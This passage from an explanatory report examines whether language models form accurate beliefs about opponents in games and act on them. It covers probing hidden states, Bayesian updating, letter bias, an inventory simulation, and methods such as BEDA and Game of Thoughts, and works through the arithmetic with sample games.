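Without these allowances, the figures relative to random choice would be 0.17 and 0.42, so the mix of games could account for much of the apparent deterioration. The rest may reflect harder arithmetic. Comparing three actions takes nine multiplications instead of the four needed for two, and the best two of three actions are usually closer in value than two actions alone. A model that answers immediately has to do all of this before it produces its first token.

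### Size and training

Larger models do not reliably have more accurate beliefs. Within the Qwen3 family, Sobotka and colleagues found that the 32B model had the most accurate beliefs on average, but whether the 8B or the 14B model was more accurate depended on the quantity. They did not compare how well the three sizes turned beliefs into choices.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, asked whether scaling alone is enough for good strategic decisions. They tested 22 models, and those that reasoned most deeply included o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, all trained to reason before answering. An earlier study, *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), also found that reasoning models outperformed standard ones, and often people too. But Jia and colleagues found that longer chains of reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions.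 Assigning a model a demographic identity also changed its performance, even though the identity does not affect the payoffs. GPT-4o, for example, improved when given a female identity.

They also found that models reason in different styles, some of which do not use beliefs. A maximin player chooses the action with the best worst case. In the worked game, the worst outcome is 2 points for action A and 5 for action B, so it always chooses B. If it believes the opponent will play A with probability 0.3, A has an expected value of 6.2 points and B 5.3, so it gives up 0.9 points a round on average. Its arithmetic and forecast may both be correct, but its rule ignores the forecast. A more capable model that followed this rule would apply it more reliably and still show a belief-action gap.

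### Why outsiders cannot check a closed model's internal beliefs

Probing and steering require access to a model's hidden state when it chooses an action, which the developers of closed models do not provide. With that access, researchers can track a belief even while the model reasons. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that, in most of its repeated games, the probability of the optimal action was higher when the probe showed a stronger belief in the opponent's true type.

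Outsiders have to work from a closed model's text and, where the developer provides them, its token probabilities. In a two-action game, the probabilities of A and B amount to a single number, which very different beliefs can produce. In the worked game, a player who believes the opponent will play A with probability 0.7 and has a bias of 2 towards the letter A will choose A with probability 0.525. So will an unbiased player who believes the opponent will play A with probability 0.41.

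An outsider could estimate a model's belief by changing one payoff in small steps until the model switched actions, then calculating the belief that would justify the switch, but this assumes that the model best-responds, which is what the test is supposed to establish. Asking the model for its belief avoids that assumption but measures only its verbal belief. In the open-weight models, internal beliefs were usually more accurate than verbal ones. A closed model that always best-responds to its verbal belief could therefore still have a more accurate internal belief that it doesn't use, and only someone with access to its hidden states could find out.

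## How much is lost to wrong beliefs and how much to wrong choices

An experimenter can measure how much an agent loses to a wrong belief by giving it the right one and seeing how much more it earns. The experimenter can measure the loss from wrong choices by keeping the agent's belief and replacing its choice with the best response to that belief. These two amounts need not add up to the total loss. Suppose a player in the worked game believes the opponent plays A with probability 0.3, when the true rate is 0.7, and always picks A out of habit. Correcting only the belief gains nothing because the player still picks A, and correcting only the choice gains nothing because A is already the best response to a belief of 0.3. Correcting both gains 1.9 points a round.

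In the two-action games, replacing Llama's choice with the best response to its internal belief achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement. But forming that belief requires little more than counting the opponent's moves. When the inference is harder, the belief itself is often wrong.

### Identifying an opponent in one, two or three steps

Sobotka and colleagues tested harder inferences with the two types of opponent described earlier. Identifying an opponent's type takes one step when the prompt states how often each type plays A, and two steps when those rates also depend on the colour of the round. It takes three steps when the prompt gives only a payoff table for each type, because the model must first work out each table's equilibrium strategy.

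For the larger models, the probes' accuracy in identifying the type was above 75% with one step and below 65% with two. With three steps, it stayed level or fell further.

Accuracy should not be judged against 100%, because a short record can mislead even a player who applies probability theory perfectly. For example, an opponent who plays A 63% of the time will sometimes play it only three times in eight rounds. The table shows how often such a player would identify the type in the paper's three sample prompts, assuming eight rounds of play, with four of each colour in the two-step prompt.

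| Steps | First type's rate of A | Second type's rate of A | Perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.50 in blue rounds, 0.82 in red | 0.80 in blue rounds, 0.05 in red | 98% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 72% |

The rates in the last row come from solving the two payoff tables in the prompt. The comparison with the probes is rough, since their accuracy is an average over many games with different strategies. Still, it suggests that the models did fairly well with one step, where the evidence leaves room for error. The drop at two steps looks like a real failure of inference, because the evidence in that sample prompt is much clearer. A player who ignored the colours and only counted A's would identify the type about 83% of the time. The poor results with three steps are harder to judge, because in the sample prompt the two types play so similarly that eight rounds are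 often too few to tell them apart.

### Uneven memory of past moves

A belief can also go wrong if the model gives some observations more weight than others. Probes learned to read the opponent's first and last moves from Llama's hidden state faster than its middle moves, and were almost perfect on the first and last moves after about 20 passes through the training data.

Sobotka and colleagues compare this to the way people remember the beginning and end of a list best. They warn that an opponent could exploit it by cooperating at first, defecting in the middle and cooperating again near the end.

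An uneven memory of this kind could change which action looks best. Suppose the opponent in the worked game has played A in the first round, the last round and two of the eight in between. The true share of A is 0.4, which makes action A the better choice. If the first and last moves count double, the share becomes 6/12, or 0.5, and action B looks better.

But a move that is easy to decode does not necessarily carry more weight in the model's estimate, and the paper does not measure those weights. A simple test would be to shuffle the rounds. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the order of the rounds carries no information, so any change in the model's forecast would be an inference error.

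### Updating a belief round by round

Bayes' rule determines how far a belief should move when new evidence arrives. In the one-step prompt, the second type plays A with probability 0.63 and the first with probability 0.28. If the opponent plays A, the odds in favour of the second type should rise by a factor of 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. A player who started at even odds should then give the second type a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. If the opponent plays B instead, the factor is 0.37/0.72, or 0.51, and the probability should fall to 0.34.

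With logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition:

change in log-odds = log(chance of the move under type 2 / chance of the move under type 1)

An A should add 0.81 to the log-odds of the second type, and a B should subtract 0.67, whatever the player believed before. An experimenter can therefore check a model's updates even when its starting belief is wrong. For example, if the model's belief in the second type rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after an A, its log-odds have risen by 0.41, half of what the rule requires.

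The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the changes in a model's log-odds and the changes that Bayes' rule requires, measured across many games at the same round. It equals 1 if the two always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. A model whose log-odds always changed half as much as required would still score 1, so Sobotka and colleagues also report the slope of the line that best predicts the actual changes from the required ones, which would be 0.5 for that model.

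Early in a game, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than verbal ones, and Llama's slope was close to 1. Both kinds of belief then became less coherent. The coefficient for internal beliefs fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the two-action games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope also fell below 1, which the researchers interpret as a growing failure to react to new evidence.

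The required changes are less certain in poker and The Chameleon, because the prompts don't include the probability that a player with a given card will bet. The experimenters got these probabilities from the model itself, by telling it which card the player held and recording the probability it assigned to each action. In those games, the coefficient measures whether a model's beliefs fit its own estimates of how players behave, which may be wrong.

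One untested explanation for the decline is that the hidden state tracks the opponent's share of A moves instead of the accumulated evidence for each type. An A move in the third round raises that share from 1/2 to 2/3, but one in the eleventh raises it only from 5/10 to 6/11. A belief based on the share would therefore move less and less, although under Bayes' rule the steps should stay the same size. Errors in the probe's readings would also obscure small movements more than large ones, which would lower the correlation.

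The late decline probably lowers the score by only a few points against a fixed opponent. After ten typical rounds against the second type, a perfect reasoner would already be about 93% sure of the opponent's type, so one more move would rarely change the best response. The decline would lower the score more against an opponent who switched strategy halfway through, but the two-action games did not include one.

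### Better choices when the type is harder to read

If wrong beliefs were the main cause of bad play, choices should get worse as the inference gets harder, but they did so only from one step to two. Over that range, the rate of best responses to the opponent's true type fell along with the accuracy of beliefs. With three steps, where the type was hardest to decode, the rate rose to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen3 32B, as reported earlier.

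Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models skipped identifying the type, or that the strategies listed in the easier prompts misled them. Both explanations are hard to test with this design, because the amount of information in the prompt changed along with the number of steps. The one-step prompt listed two strategies and the two-step prompt listed four, along with the round colours. The three-step prompt listed none. All three included the payoff tables, which the main experiment on beliefs had left out of the one-step and two-step prompts.

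A cleaner experiment would keep the three-step games and add each type's equilibrium strategy to the prompt. The model would then have only one step left, with the same opponents and payoffs. If its best-response rate fell, the extra information would be the cause.

The games may also have been easier to play than the types were to identify. If the payoffs were random, two-thirds of these zero-sum games have an equilibrium in which each player always makes the same move. An opponent who follows it is easy to predict from its past moves. In the other third, the opponent mixes its moves, so neither choice is a mistake, as noted earlier.

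*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* found a similar split in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Against an opponent who moved at random, the model identified the opponent's strategy only 26% of the time but gave the best action an average probability of 0.87. The best response to a random player is to defect, which the model also tended to do when it was unsure.

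The model's belief about its opponent mattered much more against tit-for-tat, which copies the model's previous move and so rewards cooperation. In almost half of these rounds, the model settled on the wrong opponent, often one who always defects, and then defected itself. In 94.6% of the rounds where it settled on the wrong opponent, it had correctly identified tit-for-tat earlier in its reasoning. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and constant defection leave the same record.

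### Poker beliefs that ignore the evidence

A 2026 workshop study of Llama 3.1 70B provides a clearer case of faulty beliefs. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked the model about its opponent's hand in two-player poker. They compared its 1,084 answers with two calculated beliefs, one based only on the cards and the other also on what the opponent's actions revealed.

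The model gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, while the calculated figure was 66%. Its beliefs were also closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's actions than to the one that used them, but only by 0.014 on a distance scale that never exceeds 1. The error on weak hands is therefore the more striking result.

An error of this size would lose chips even for a player who always made the best choice given its beliefs. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the opponent bets another 100, and the player's hand beats only trash. Calling risks 100 chips to win 200. If the opponent has trash 66% of the time, calling gains 0.66 × 200 − 0.34 × 100 = 98 chips on average. A player who believes the figure is 17% expects calling to lose 49 chips, so it folds. The belief-action gap is zero, and the wrong belief accounts for the whole average loss of 98 chips.

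The model's updates were three to six times too large and correlated at only about 0.06 with the changes that Bayes' rule required. This is compatible with the finding that Llama under-reacts, because the slope of a fitted line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the actual spread to the required spread. If the updates were three to six times too spread out, the slope would be between 0.18 and 0.36. A slope below 1 can therefore come from large, erratic updates as well as from small ones, and only the size of the updates distinguishes the two.

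These were all verbal beliefs, so the model may have held a better estimate than it reported. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) raises the same concern about medical diagnosis. It suggests that fine-tuning could make a model state poorly calibrated probabilities even when it "knows better" internally. The paper asks models for the probability that a patient has a condition and for a decision, such as yes, no or abstain. It then checks whether any rational agent could hold those probabilities and make those decisions. A similar check in poker would compare the model's stated beliefs with its bets.

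### A business simulation with a fair reference player

In longer tasks, a single bad decision can affect costs for weeks, which makes it harder to tell what caused a loss. *STOCKTAKE* addresses this with a simulation in which a model manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Each week the model reads a dashboard and places an order, which it must explain in writing. Shipping a unit by the faster sea route normally costs $4 and takes about three weeks, while flying it in costs $15 and takes one week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week.

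Six hidden conditions affect these costs: demand, the supplier's reliability, freight rates, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each shifts at random between normal and bad periods, and the dashboard shows only noisy signs of them. The model's orders do not influence these conditions, so players given the same random seed face the same events.

*STOCKTAKE* scores each model against a reference player that sees the same dashboard, so that missing information does not count as a failure to act. This player uses Bayes' rule to track the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures, and picks the cheapest option from a short menu. A simple rule sets the other end of the scale. It ignores all the warning signs and orders enough each week to bring stock and goods in transit up to about 93 units.

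skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference player)

With one seed, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference player $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, the reference player saved $2,169 and the model saved $562. The model's skill was therefore 562/2,169, or 0.26, which means it captured about a quarter of what the warning signs were worth.

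A small language model measured beliefs by reading each written explanation and listing the hidden conditions that the explanation described as current problems. The detection lag is the number of weeks between the start of a problem and its first mention. The knowing-doing rate is the share of correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which the importer still ran out of stock. Each of the four models played all fifty seeds once.

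| Model | Average skill | Problems detected | Detection lag in weeks | Knowing-doing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 88% | 0.40 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 88% | 0.42 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | 87% | 0.32 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 84% | 0.32 | 26% |

The models noticed problems at nearly the same rate, but their costs were very different. Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than the rule that ignores every sign. The paper concludes that the models fail mainly at choosing actions, not at working out the hidden conditions.

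The knowing-doing rate only weakly supports this conclusion. It peaked at 34% to 43% in seeds where long port congestion overlapped with rising demand, but severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. All four models ran out of stock more often in the problem weeks they diagnosed than in those they missed (34% versus 19% for Claude Sonnet 5). A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks before the diagnosis. The rate also doesn't count cases where a model avoids shortages by spending too much, which appears to be how Grok and DeepSeek lost money.

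The written explanations show agents ordering both too little and too much in response to disruptions they had identified. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed port congestion in week 16. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way, held up by the same congestion. In another run, DeepSeek correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra goods and ordered 80 units, although 117 were already in transit and demand was about 20 a week. Its skill in that run was −1.45.

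The paper counts neither case as a failure of detection, but a model can identify a congestion or closure and still misjudge how long it will last, which also affects the right order. Claude may have underestimated how long the port would stay congested, and DeepSeek may have overestimated how long the canal would stay closed. The reference player has the true odds, such as an 85% chance that a congested port will still be congested the following week, up to a limit of eight weeks, while the models receive only a general description. Some of their shortfall could therefore come from wrong beliefs about duration.

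The detection score also does not penalize false alarms, so a model that named all six problems every week would detect everything with no lag. False alarms do not seem to explain Claude's overspending, since in the seeds where it did worse than the simple rule, about nine in ten of its air orders coincided with real disruptions. The paper gives no such figure for Grok or DeepSeek.

All the models received the same description, so missing information about duration cannot explain all the differences between them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 still beat the simple rule in 42 and 40 of the 50 seeds, respectively. If each model were asked every week for the probability that a problem will last another two weeks, the answers would show whether the other models made worse forecasts or made worse use of similar ones.

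### Which settings point to which fault

A model can form wrong beliefs and also fail to act on them, as in the card, dice and board games that Kingston and colleagues used. They compared each stated belief with the one that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, regardless of the model's real opponent. The stated beliefs were only 16% to 29% of the way from a uniform guess to that benchmark, and the models' actions were only a little more consistent with those beliefs than random choices would be. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* also reports both factual misunderstandings and actions that depart from the model's own reasoning.

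The evidence that wrong choices cause the loss is strongest in the two-action games, where a count of past moves is a good enough belief and the model still misses points. Wrong beliefs are the more likely cause when a model has to combine several clues, as in the two-step games, or interpret an opponent's bets. The three-step games do not clearly support either explanation, because a model could often play well in them without knowing the opponent's type. In *STOCKTAKE*, the models detect problems at similar rates, so the differences between them are more likely to come from their choices, but the share of the loss that choices explain is unknown without the models' forecasts of how long each problem would last.

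## Whether stating the belief in the prompt improves play

A simple remedy for bad choices would be to write the model's estimate of its opponent into the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to retrieve it from its hidden state. Sobotka and colleagues call this explicit conditioning. Under implicit conditioning, the prompt contains only the game and its history, and the model acts on whatever estimate it has formed.

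### The decoded belief written out

The experimenters added the belief decoded by the probe to the prompt as text and compared the model's play with and without it. In the worked game, the added text might be "Player 1 plays action A with probability 0.7". The paper includes many of its prompts but not this one, so the actual wording may differ.

The comparison covered 2,000 trials each of the two-action games and poker, and 300 of The Chameleon. Sobotka and colleagues measured how much the stated belief changed the model's action probabilities (by total variation distance) and its expected payoff. They describe the shift in probabilities as large, but neither way of playing consistently earned more. They give no values in the text for individual games or models.

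A large shift need not bring a large gain, because the distance has no direction. With two actions, the two measures are related by a simple formula:

change in payoff = change in the probability of the better action × its lead

Suppose a model playing the worked game chooses A with probability 0.6. If the stated belief lowers this to 0.3, the model gains 0.3 × 1.9 = 0.57 points a round, but if it raises the probability to 0.9, the model loses the same amount, even though the distance is 0.3 in both cases. Large shifts with no reliable gain therefore suggest that the models often moved towards the worse action, or that they moved most in games where the choice of action had little effect on the points earned.

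Sobotka and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to a belief in the prompt than to one in the hidden state. This is plausible because steering had only weak effects, but the two experiments use different scales. One counts how often the probabilities moved in the right direction, and the other measures how far they moved in any direction. Any extra sentence about probabilities might also change a model's answer. Stating a random belief in some trials would show how much of the shift depends on the belief's content.

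### Why the payoffs did not follow

The model had plenty of room to improve. In the payoff test, a program that combined Llama's decoded belief with the payoff table captured nearly all of the possible improvement. Giving the model the same kind of belief as text brought no reliable gain. In the two-action games, this suggests that the model fell short because, unlike the program, it did not compare expected payoffs.

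Stating the belief saves the model from counting past moves but adds no evidence, because the prompt already contains the history. The model still has to weight four payoffs and compare two sums before it answers with a single letter. In the half of games that have a dominant action, the belief does not affect which action is best.

The added sentence may also mislead the model. The words "plays action A with probability 0.7" could make it more likely to answer A, which is the wrong response in the worked game. Across random games, always copying the opponent's more likely letter would average 5 points a round, the same as tossing a coin, because the payoffs are unrelated to the letters.

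In poker, the best action depends on more than the opponent's card. Suppose a model holds a 15 and reads that an opponent probably holds an 8. The model would probably beat that player, but the best bet also depends on how large a bet the opponent would call with an 8, and on the third player's card.

In The Chameleon, the stated belief may have been about the secret word, as it was in the steering experiments. If so, the prompt may have contained a worse guess than the model could have made itself, because the decoded belief about the word was less accurate than the verbal one.

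### Less letter bias without more points

Stating the belief in the prompt did reduce the model's preference for the letter A. Across 1,000 two-action games, the model became more likely to choose B when B was the best response to its internal belief, and it split its choices more evenly between the two letters. Sobotka and colleagues found the same improvement when they listed B first.

The sigmoid formula from the discussion of bias shows how a model could lose much of a bias that lowers its payoffs and still earn no more. The table uses the worked game, where B is better, and the same game with its rows exchanged, where A is better. Sensitivity, λ, is how strongly the player responds to payoffs.

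| Player | Chance of choosing A when A is better | Chance of choosing B when B is better | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of 2 towards A, sensitivity 1 | 0.98 | 0.475 | 0.52 points |
| No bias, sensitivity 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.25 points |
| No bias, sensitivity 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.52 points |

Removing the bias alone would halve the loss. But if stating the belief also made the model about half as sensitive to the payoffs, its choices would be no better on average, even though they would look much less biased between the letters.

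Another possibility is that Llama earned more in the two-action games, where the bias shrank, while other models or games showed losses. The finding that neither version earns consistently more covers three games and three models, so it doesn't rule this out. Reporting payoffs separately for games where A is the better action and games where B is would distinguish these explanations.

The April version of the paper suggested adding internal beliefs to the context as one way to make agents more reliable. The results support this as a way to partly reduce letter bias, but not as a way to earn more points. This method also requires access to the hidden state.

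### An early test with GPT-3 and GPT-4

In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a similar question by testing much older models, OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They divided rational play into forming a clear preference, forming a belief and choosing the best action, and tested each part with a different game.

One study used a ring-network game, in which each player's payoff depends on a neighbour's move. It compared models that kept their beliefs implicit, wrote a belief down first, or received one from the experimenters. Without guidance, the models did not work through the decision in order. Breaking it into explicit steps improved their choices, but they still sometimes overlooked the belief or changed it before acting.

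Only the first of these errors is clearly a belief-action gap. Suppose a model in the worked game writes that the opponent plays A with probability 0.7, then decides that the opponent is about to switch, lowers the probability to 0.4 and picks A. That choice is 1.9 points worse than the best response under the first belief, but it is a best response to the revised belief, so the error is in the revision.

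The team tested belief formation with rock-paper-scissors. A win earned 2 points, a tie 1 and a loss 0, so random play averages 1. The opponents followed simple patterns, such as repeating one move, cycling through two or three, copying the model's previous move, or choosing a favourite move 70% of the time. Against an opponent that always repeated one move, GPT-3 scored close to random. GPT-4's confidence in some patterns rose as the record of play lengthened, much as people's does.

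Fan and colleagues chose this game partly because turning the belief into an action is easy. If the opponent plays rock 70% of the time and splits the rest evenly, paper earns 1.55 points on average, rock 1 and scissors 0.45. A model can find the best move by choosing what beats the opponent's most frequent move, without calculating average payoffs. A stated belief should therefore help more here than in a game with arbitrary payoffs.

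Their test of preferences shows that a model may fail to act on a plain statement in the prompt even when nothing is uncertain. In a dictator game, one player chooses between two ways of dividing money and the other has to accept. The prompt assigned the model a preference, such as self-interest or altruism. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all chose correctly every time when told to favour themselves. When told to favour the other player, GPT-3 chose correctly in 1 of 30 trials, GPT-3.5 in 24 and GPT-4 in all 30. In one example, GPT-3.5 picked the division with the largest total, apparently treating that as the best outcome for the recipient.

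### Stating every belief or only some

*MindDial* (2023) added estimates of beliefs to dialogue models, including LLaMA-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The estimates covered what the speaker believed and what the speaker thought the other person believed, and adding either kind improved the results. When two speakers had to find common ground, prompts that emphasised the differences between the two sets of beliefs usually worked best.

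Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, argue that accurate estimates are not enough, because a model that receives all of them has no rule for deciding which to use. Their system applies such a rule before the language model writes anything. They tested it in a game where a keeper tries to mislead a burglar about which of two containers holds a valuable object. The system starts with a fixed list of facts about the room. A small neural network, trained on separate dialogues, estimates which facts are true and which the burglar knows. The system then selects a fact that meets two conditions:

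P(the fact is true) ≥ 1 − ε

P(the burglar does not know the fact) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is a small allowance for error. The language model is unchanged and writes the keeper's next message using the selected fact. In a cooperative game, the system reverses the second condition and selects facts that the other speaker probably knows.

The rule controls only the prompt, not the message the model writes. In one printed example, a watch is in a resin container that is making a noise. The keeper truthfully mentions the noises but presents them as a reason to avoid the container, and the burglar opens the wrong one. The keeper also claims that the other container has been untouched for a while, although the burglar's friend opened it three hours earlier.

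Across seven models, the keeper's average success rate was 56.9% with no belief estimates, 58.8% with random ones and 68.3% with the trained network's estimates. Random estimates added only about 2 points, compared with 11 for the trained network's, so most of the benefit came from the accuracy of the network's estimates. The gain from the network's estimates ranged from 5.0 points for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 to 20.6 for GPT-4.1 nano.

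In the cooperative game, Mutual Friends, each of two agents has a list of friends described by attributes such as employer and college subject, and they must find the one friend who appears on both lists. This game allows a more direct comparison with stating every belief estimate in the prompt, because Li and colleagues also ran *MindDial* that way on two of the models. The table gives the percentage of successful games.

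| Model | No estimates | Random estimates | All estimates stated | Selected estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 24.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4 | 75.0 | 75.1 | 76.0 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.8 | 33.3 | – | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3 | 15.9 | – | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.7 | 41.1 | – | 64.1 |

Stating every estimate in the prompt more than doubled GPT-3.5's success rate but hardly changed GPT-4's. Selecting among the estimates helped both models more. The average gain from selection was 9.3 points, mostly because of GPT-3.5. The other four models gained 4.0 points on average, and the smaller Qwen model did slightly worse than with no estimates.

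Random estimates cut GPT-4o mini's success rate by more than half, so the model was acting on what its prompt contained. This fits the large shifts that Sobotka and colleagues saw when they stated beliefs in games. A belief in the prompt can strongly affect behaviour, which makes its accuracy more important.

The advantage of selection over stating everything is less certain, because the two methods may have used estimates of different quality. In Mutual Friends, the trained network's predictions were 90% accurate. Giving the language model all these predictions, without the selection rule, would isolate the rule's effect.

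Li and colleagues also tested their system on a negotiation in which two campers divide supplies. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, its deals had the highest average value of the methods compared, though its belief estimates were only 74% accurate.

### What makes a stated belief useful

A good belief helps more directly in Mutual Friends than in the two-action games. An agent that knows which attributes the other speaker has in mind already knows roughly what to talk about. In the two-action games, either action can be the better choice at a belief of 0.7, depending on the payoffs.

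In a coordination game where both players earn a point if they choose the same letter and nothing otherwise, the best response to an opponent who plays A with probability 0.7 is A. A model that merely copied the likelier letter from the prompt would therefore appear rational. In the random games, copying would earn no more than a coin toss, so success at coordination is weak evidence that a model can combine a belief with payoffs.

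The source of the belief also matters. In the dialogue experiments, a separately trained network supplied estimates that the language model might not have formed. Sobotka and colleagues gave each model an estimate, decoded from its own hidden state, about an opponent whose moves were already in the prompt. A model that writes its own belief can use evidence that a fixed list of facts leaves out, but an early mistake becomes part of its later input.

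Whether a model can reason before answering may matter more than either. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli let models write before answering, and most responded well when the prompt described their opponent. In the two-action games, the models that Sobotka and colleagues tested with stated beliefs could not write first. A stated belief therefore seems to help a model that can work out its consequences but does little for one that must answer immediately.

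The results for closed models with a scratchpad fit this pattern, but they do not separate the effect of stating a belief from the effect of doing the arithmetic, because a scratchpad allows both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down its belief about the opponent before choosing, and its letter bias mostly disappeared. Sobotka and colleagues see this as support for putting beliefs into words, but their own test of stated beliefs without a scratchpad produced no consistent gain in payoff.

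Giving the model progressively more help in the prompt could show which step fails. In the worked game, the first prompt would give only the history, and the second would add that the opponent plays A with probability 0.7. The third would add that action A is worth 3.8 points on average and action B 5.7. If the model's play improved only with the third prompt, the multiplication would be the likely obstacle. If the model still often chose A with that prompt, the cause would have to be something else, such as a bias toward the letter A or an aim other than earning points.

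### Giving the comparison to a program

In *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025), a language model suggests moves, but ordinary software compares the payoffs. Most of the reported results use Llama-2-70B, an older model than the Llama that Sobotka's team studied.

Their main example is Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide their troops among battlefields. A player wins a battlefield by sending more troops to it, and whoever wins more battlefields wins. When the researchers just asked the model for a move, 12 of the 13 allocations it favoured were easy to beat. The two most common each left two battlefields empty, so they could at best draw.

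Before the model chose, they also asked it to explain what it expected the opponent to do. Its allocations then beat random play more often but were not consistently strong. When they extended the method so that the model had to respond to its own earlier suggestion, they reported a success rate of only 2%. Writing down its belief did little to help the model, which could not find a good reply to the play it expected.

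The simplest of their three algorithms uses a best-response loop:

1. The program starts with a mixed strategy, a set of possible moves with probabilities, which stands for the opponent.
2. It draws a move from this strategy, tells the model to expect it, and asks for a reply. Repeating this gives a list of candidate moves.
3. It plays every candidate against a new sample of the opponent's moves and records which candidate earns the highest average payoff.
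4. It repeats the comparison many times. The share of comparisons that each candidate wins becomes its probability in the next mixed strategy, and the loop starts again.

The prompt in the second step states what the opponent will do, which is a form of explicit conditioning. But a poor reply does little harm, because the program discards candidates that score badly.

Another version uses fictitious play, which tests candidates against a mixture of all earlier strategies instead of only the latest. The last version keeps a growing list of moves, calculates a Nash equilibrium among them, and adds the model's most frequent reply to that equilibrium.

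The researchers measured exploitability, which is how much an opponent who knew a strategy could gain by playing the best response to it. Lower values are better.

| Game | Best-response loop | Fictitious play | Equilibrium version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Money request (11 to 20) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tennis coach | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| All-pay auction | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

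In the tennis coach game, each coach decides the order in which four players of different ability will compete. In the all-pay auction, both bidders pay their bids, but only the higher bidder wins the prize.

The best-response loop never settled in Colonel Blotto or the tennis game. Each new strategy beat the previous one but could lose to the one before that, so the strategies cycled every three or four rounds. Fictitious play avoided this by making each new strategy play against all earlier ones. The zeros in the money request game are surprising because an opponent can exploit any single request, and only a precise mixture of requests is safe.

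A model can have low exploitability without playing skillfully. In Colonel Blotto, the unaided model also scored fairly well on this measure because it spread its choices almost at random, which gave an opponent little to predict. Payoffs against the unaided model are therefore a useful second test. All three algorithms did better than the direct request and the written-belief prompt in Colonel Blotto, although the best-response loop's advantage was unstable. In the money request game, they tied with both. In the auction, the equilibrium version tied with the direct request and lost to the written-belief prompt.

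Kempinski and colleagues prove that a simplified form of the equilibrium version eventually finds a true equilibrium, provided the model has some chance of suggesting every possible move. The proof works because the list eventually contains every move, and the program can then solve the whole game. Choosing moves at random would also meet this condition. The model helps by suggesting good moves early, which matters when a game has too many moves to list.

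These algorithms look for strategies that are hard for any opponent to exploit. An agent that already has a belief about one particular opponent can use a much simpler method. In the two-action games, a program can weight each action's payoffs by the believed probabilities and pick the action with the larger total, as it did in the payoff test. This is harder in games without a printed payoff table. The reference player in *STOCKTAKE*, for example, had to simulate possible futures using true odds that the language models did not have.

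## What reasoning and training change

A model that can write before it answers can state a belief and work out what follows from it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly lost their letter bias when they had a scratchpad, but that doesn't show that their beliefs had begun to determine their choices. Okcu and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring one model's belief-action gap when it had to move immediately and again after it had reasoned.

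### A maze with every fact in view

Sobotka's team had gpt-oss-20b, one of the three models they studied, navigate the nine-by-nine text maze with the key and the locked door. At every step, the prompt showed the whole maze, including the model's position, and stated whether it held the key, but left out all earlier moves. The model wrote a reasoning trace and then chose left, right, up or down. The 200 runs contained 3,194 decisions. For the comparison without reasoning, the team used the same prompts but forced the model to name a move at once.

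Separate probes read the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Multiplying their probabilities gave a belief over the maze's 142 possible complete states. The "before" reading came from the last three tokens of the prompt, and the "after" reading from the last three tokens of the trace.

The probes were less accurate after reasoning when tested on states left out of their training. Accuracy for the key and the door fell from 100% to about 89%. The position probe's accuracy in predicting the exact cell fell from 34.8% to 13.1%, compared with 2.6% for a random guess among the 39 open cells. Its top prediction was within one step of the true cell 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards.

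Beliefs about the maze differ from beliefs about an opponent because nothing in the maze is hidden, so a model that read the prompt perfectly would have no uncertainty. If the measured belief is spread over several cells, either the model has misread the map or the probe has measured the model's belief inaccurately. The second explanation is plausible after reasoning, since the last tokens of a long trace may carry little information about the map even though the model can still attend to the prompt.

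### Splitting regret in two

Regret is how far the chosen action falls short, on average, of what the agent would earn by seeing the true state before choosing. It has two parts:

regret = belief-action gap (R) + value of perfect information (I)

In the worked game with a belief of 0.7, a player who chooses A has a regret of 6.6 − 3.8 = 2.8 points. Of this, 1.9 points are the belief-action gap and 0.9 points are the value of perfect information.

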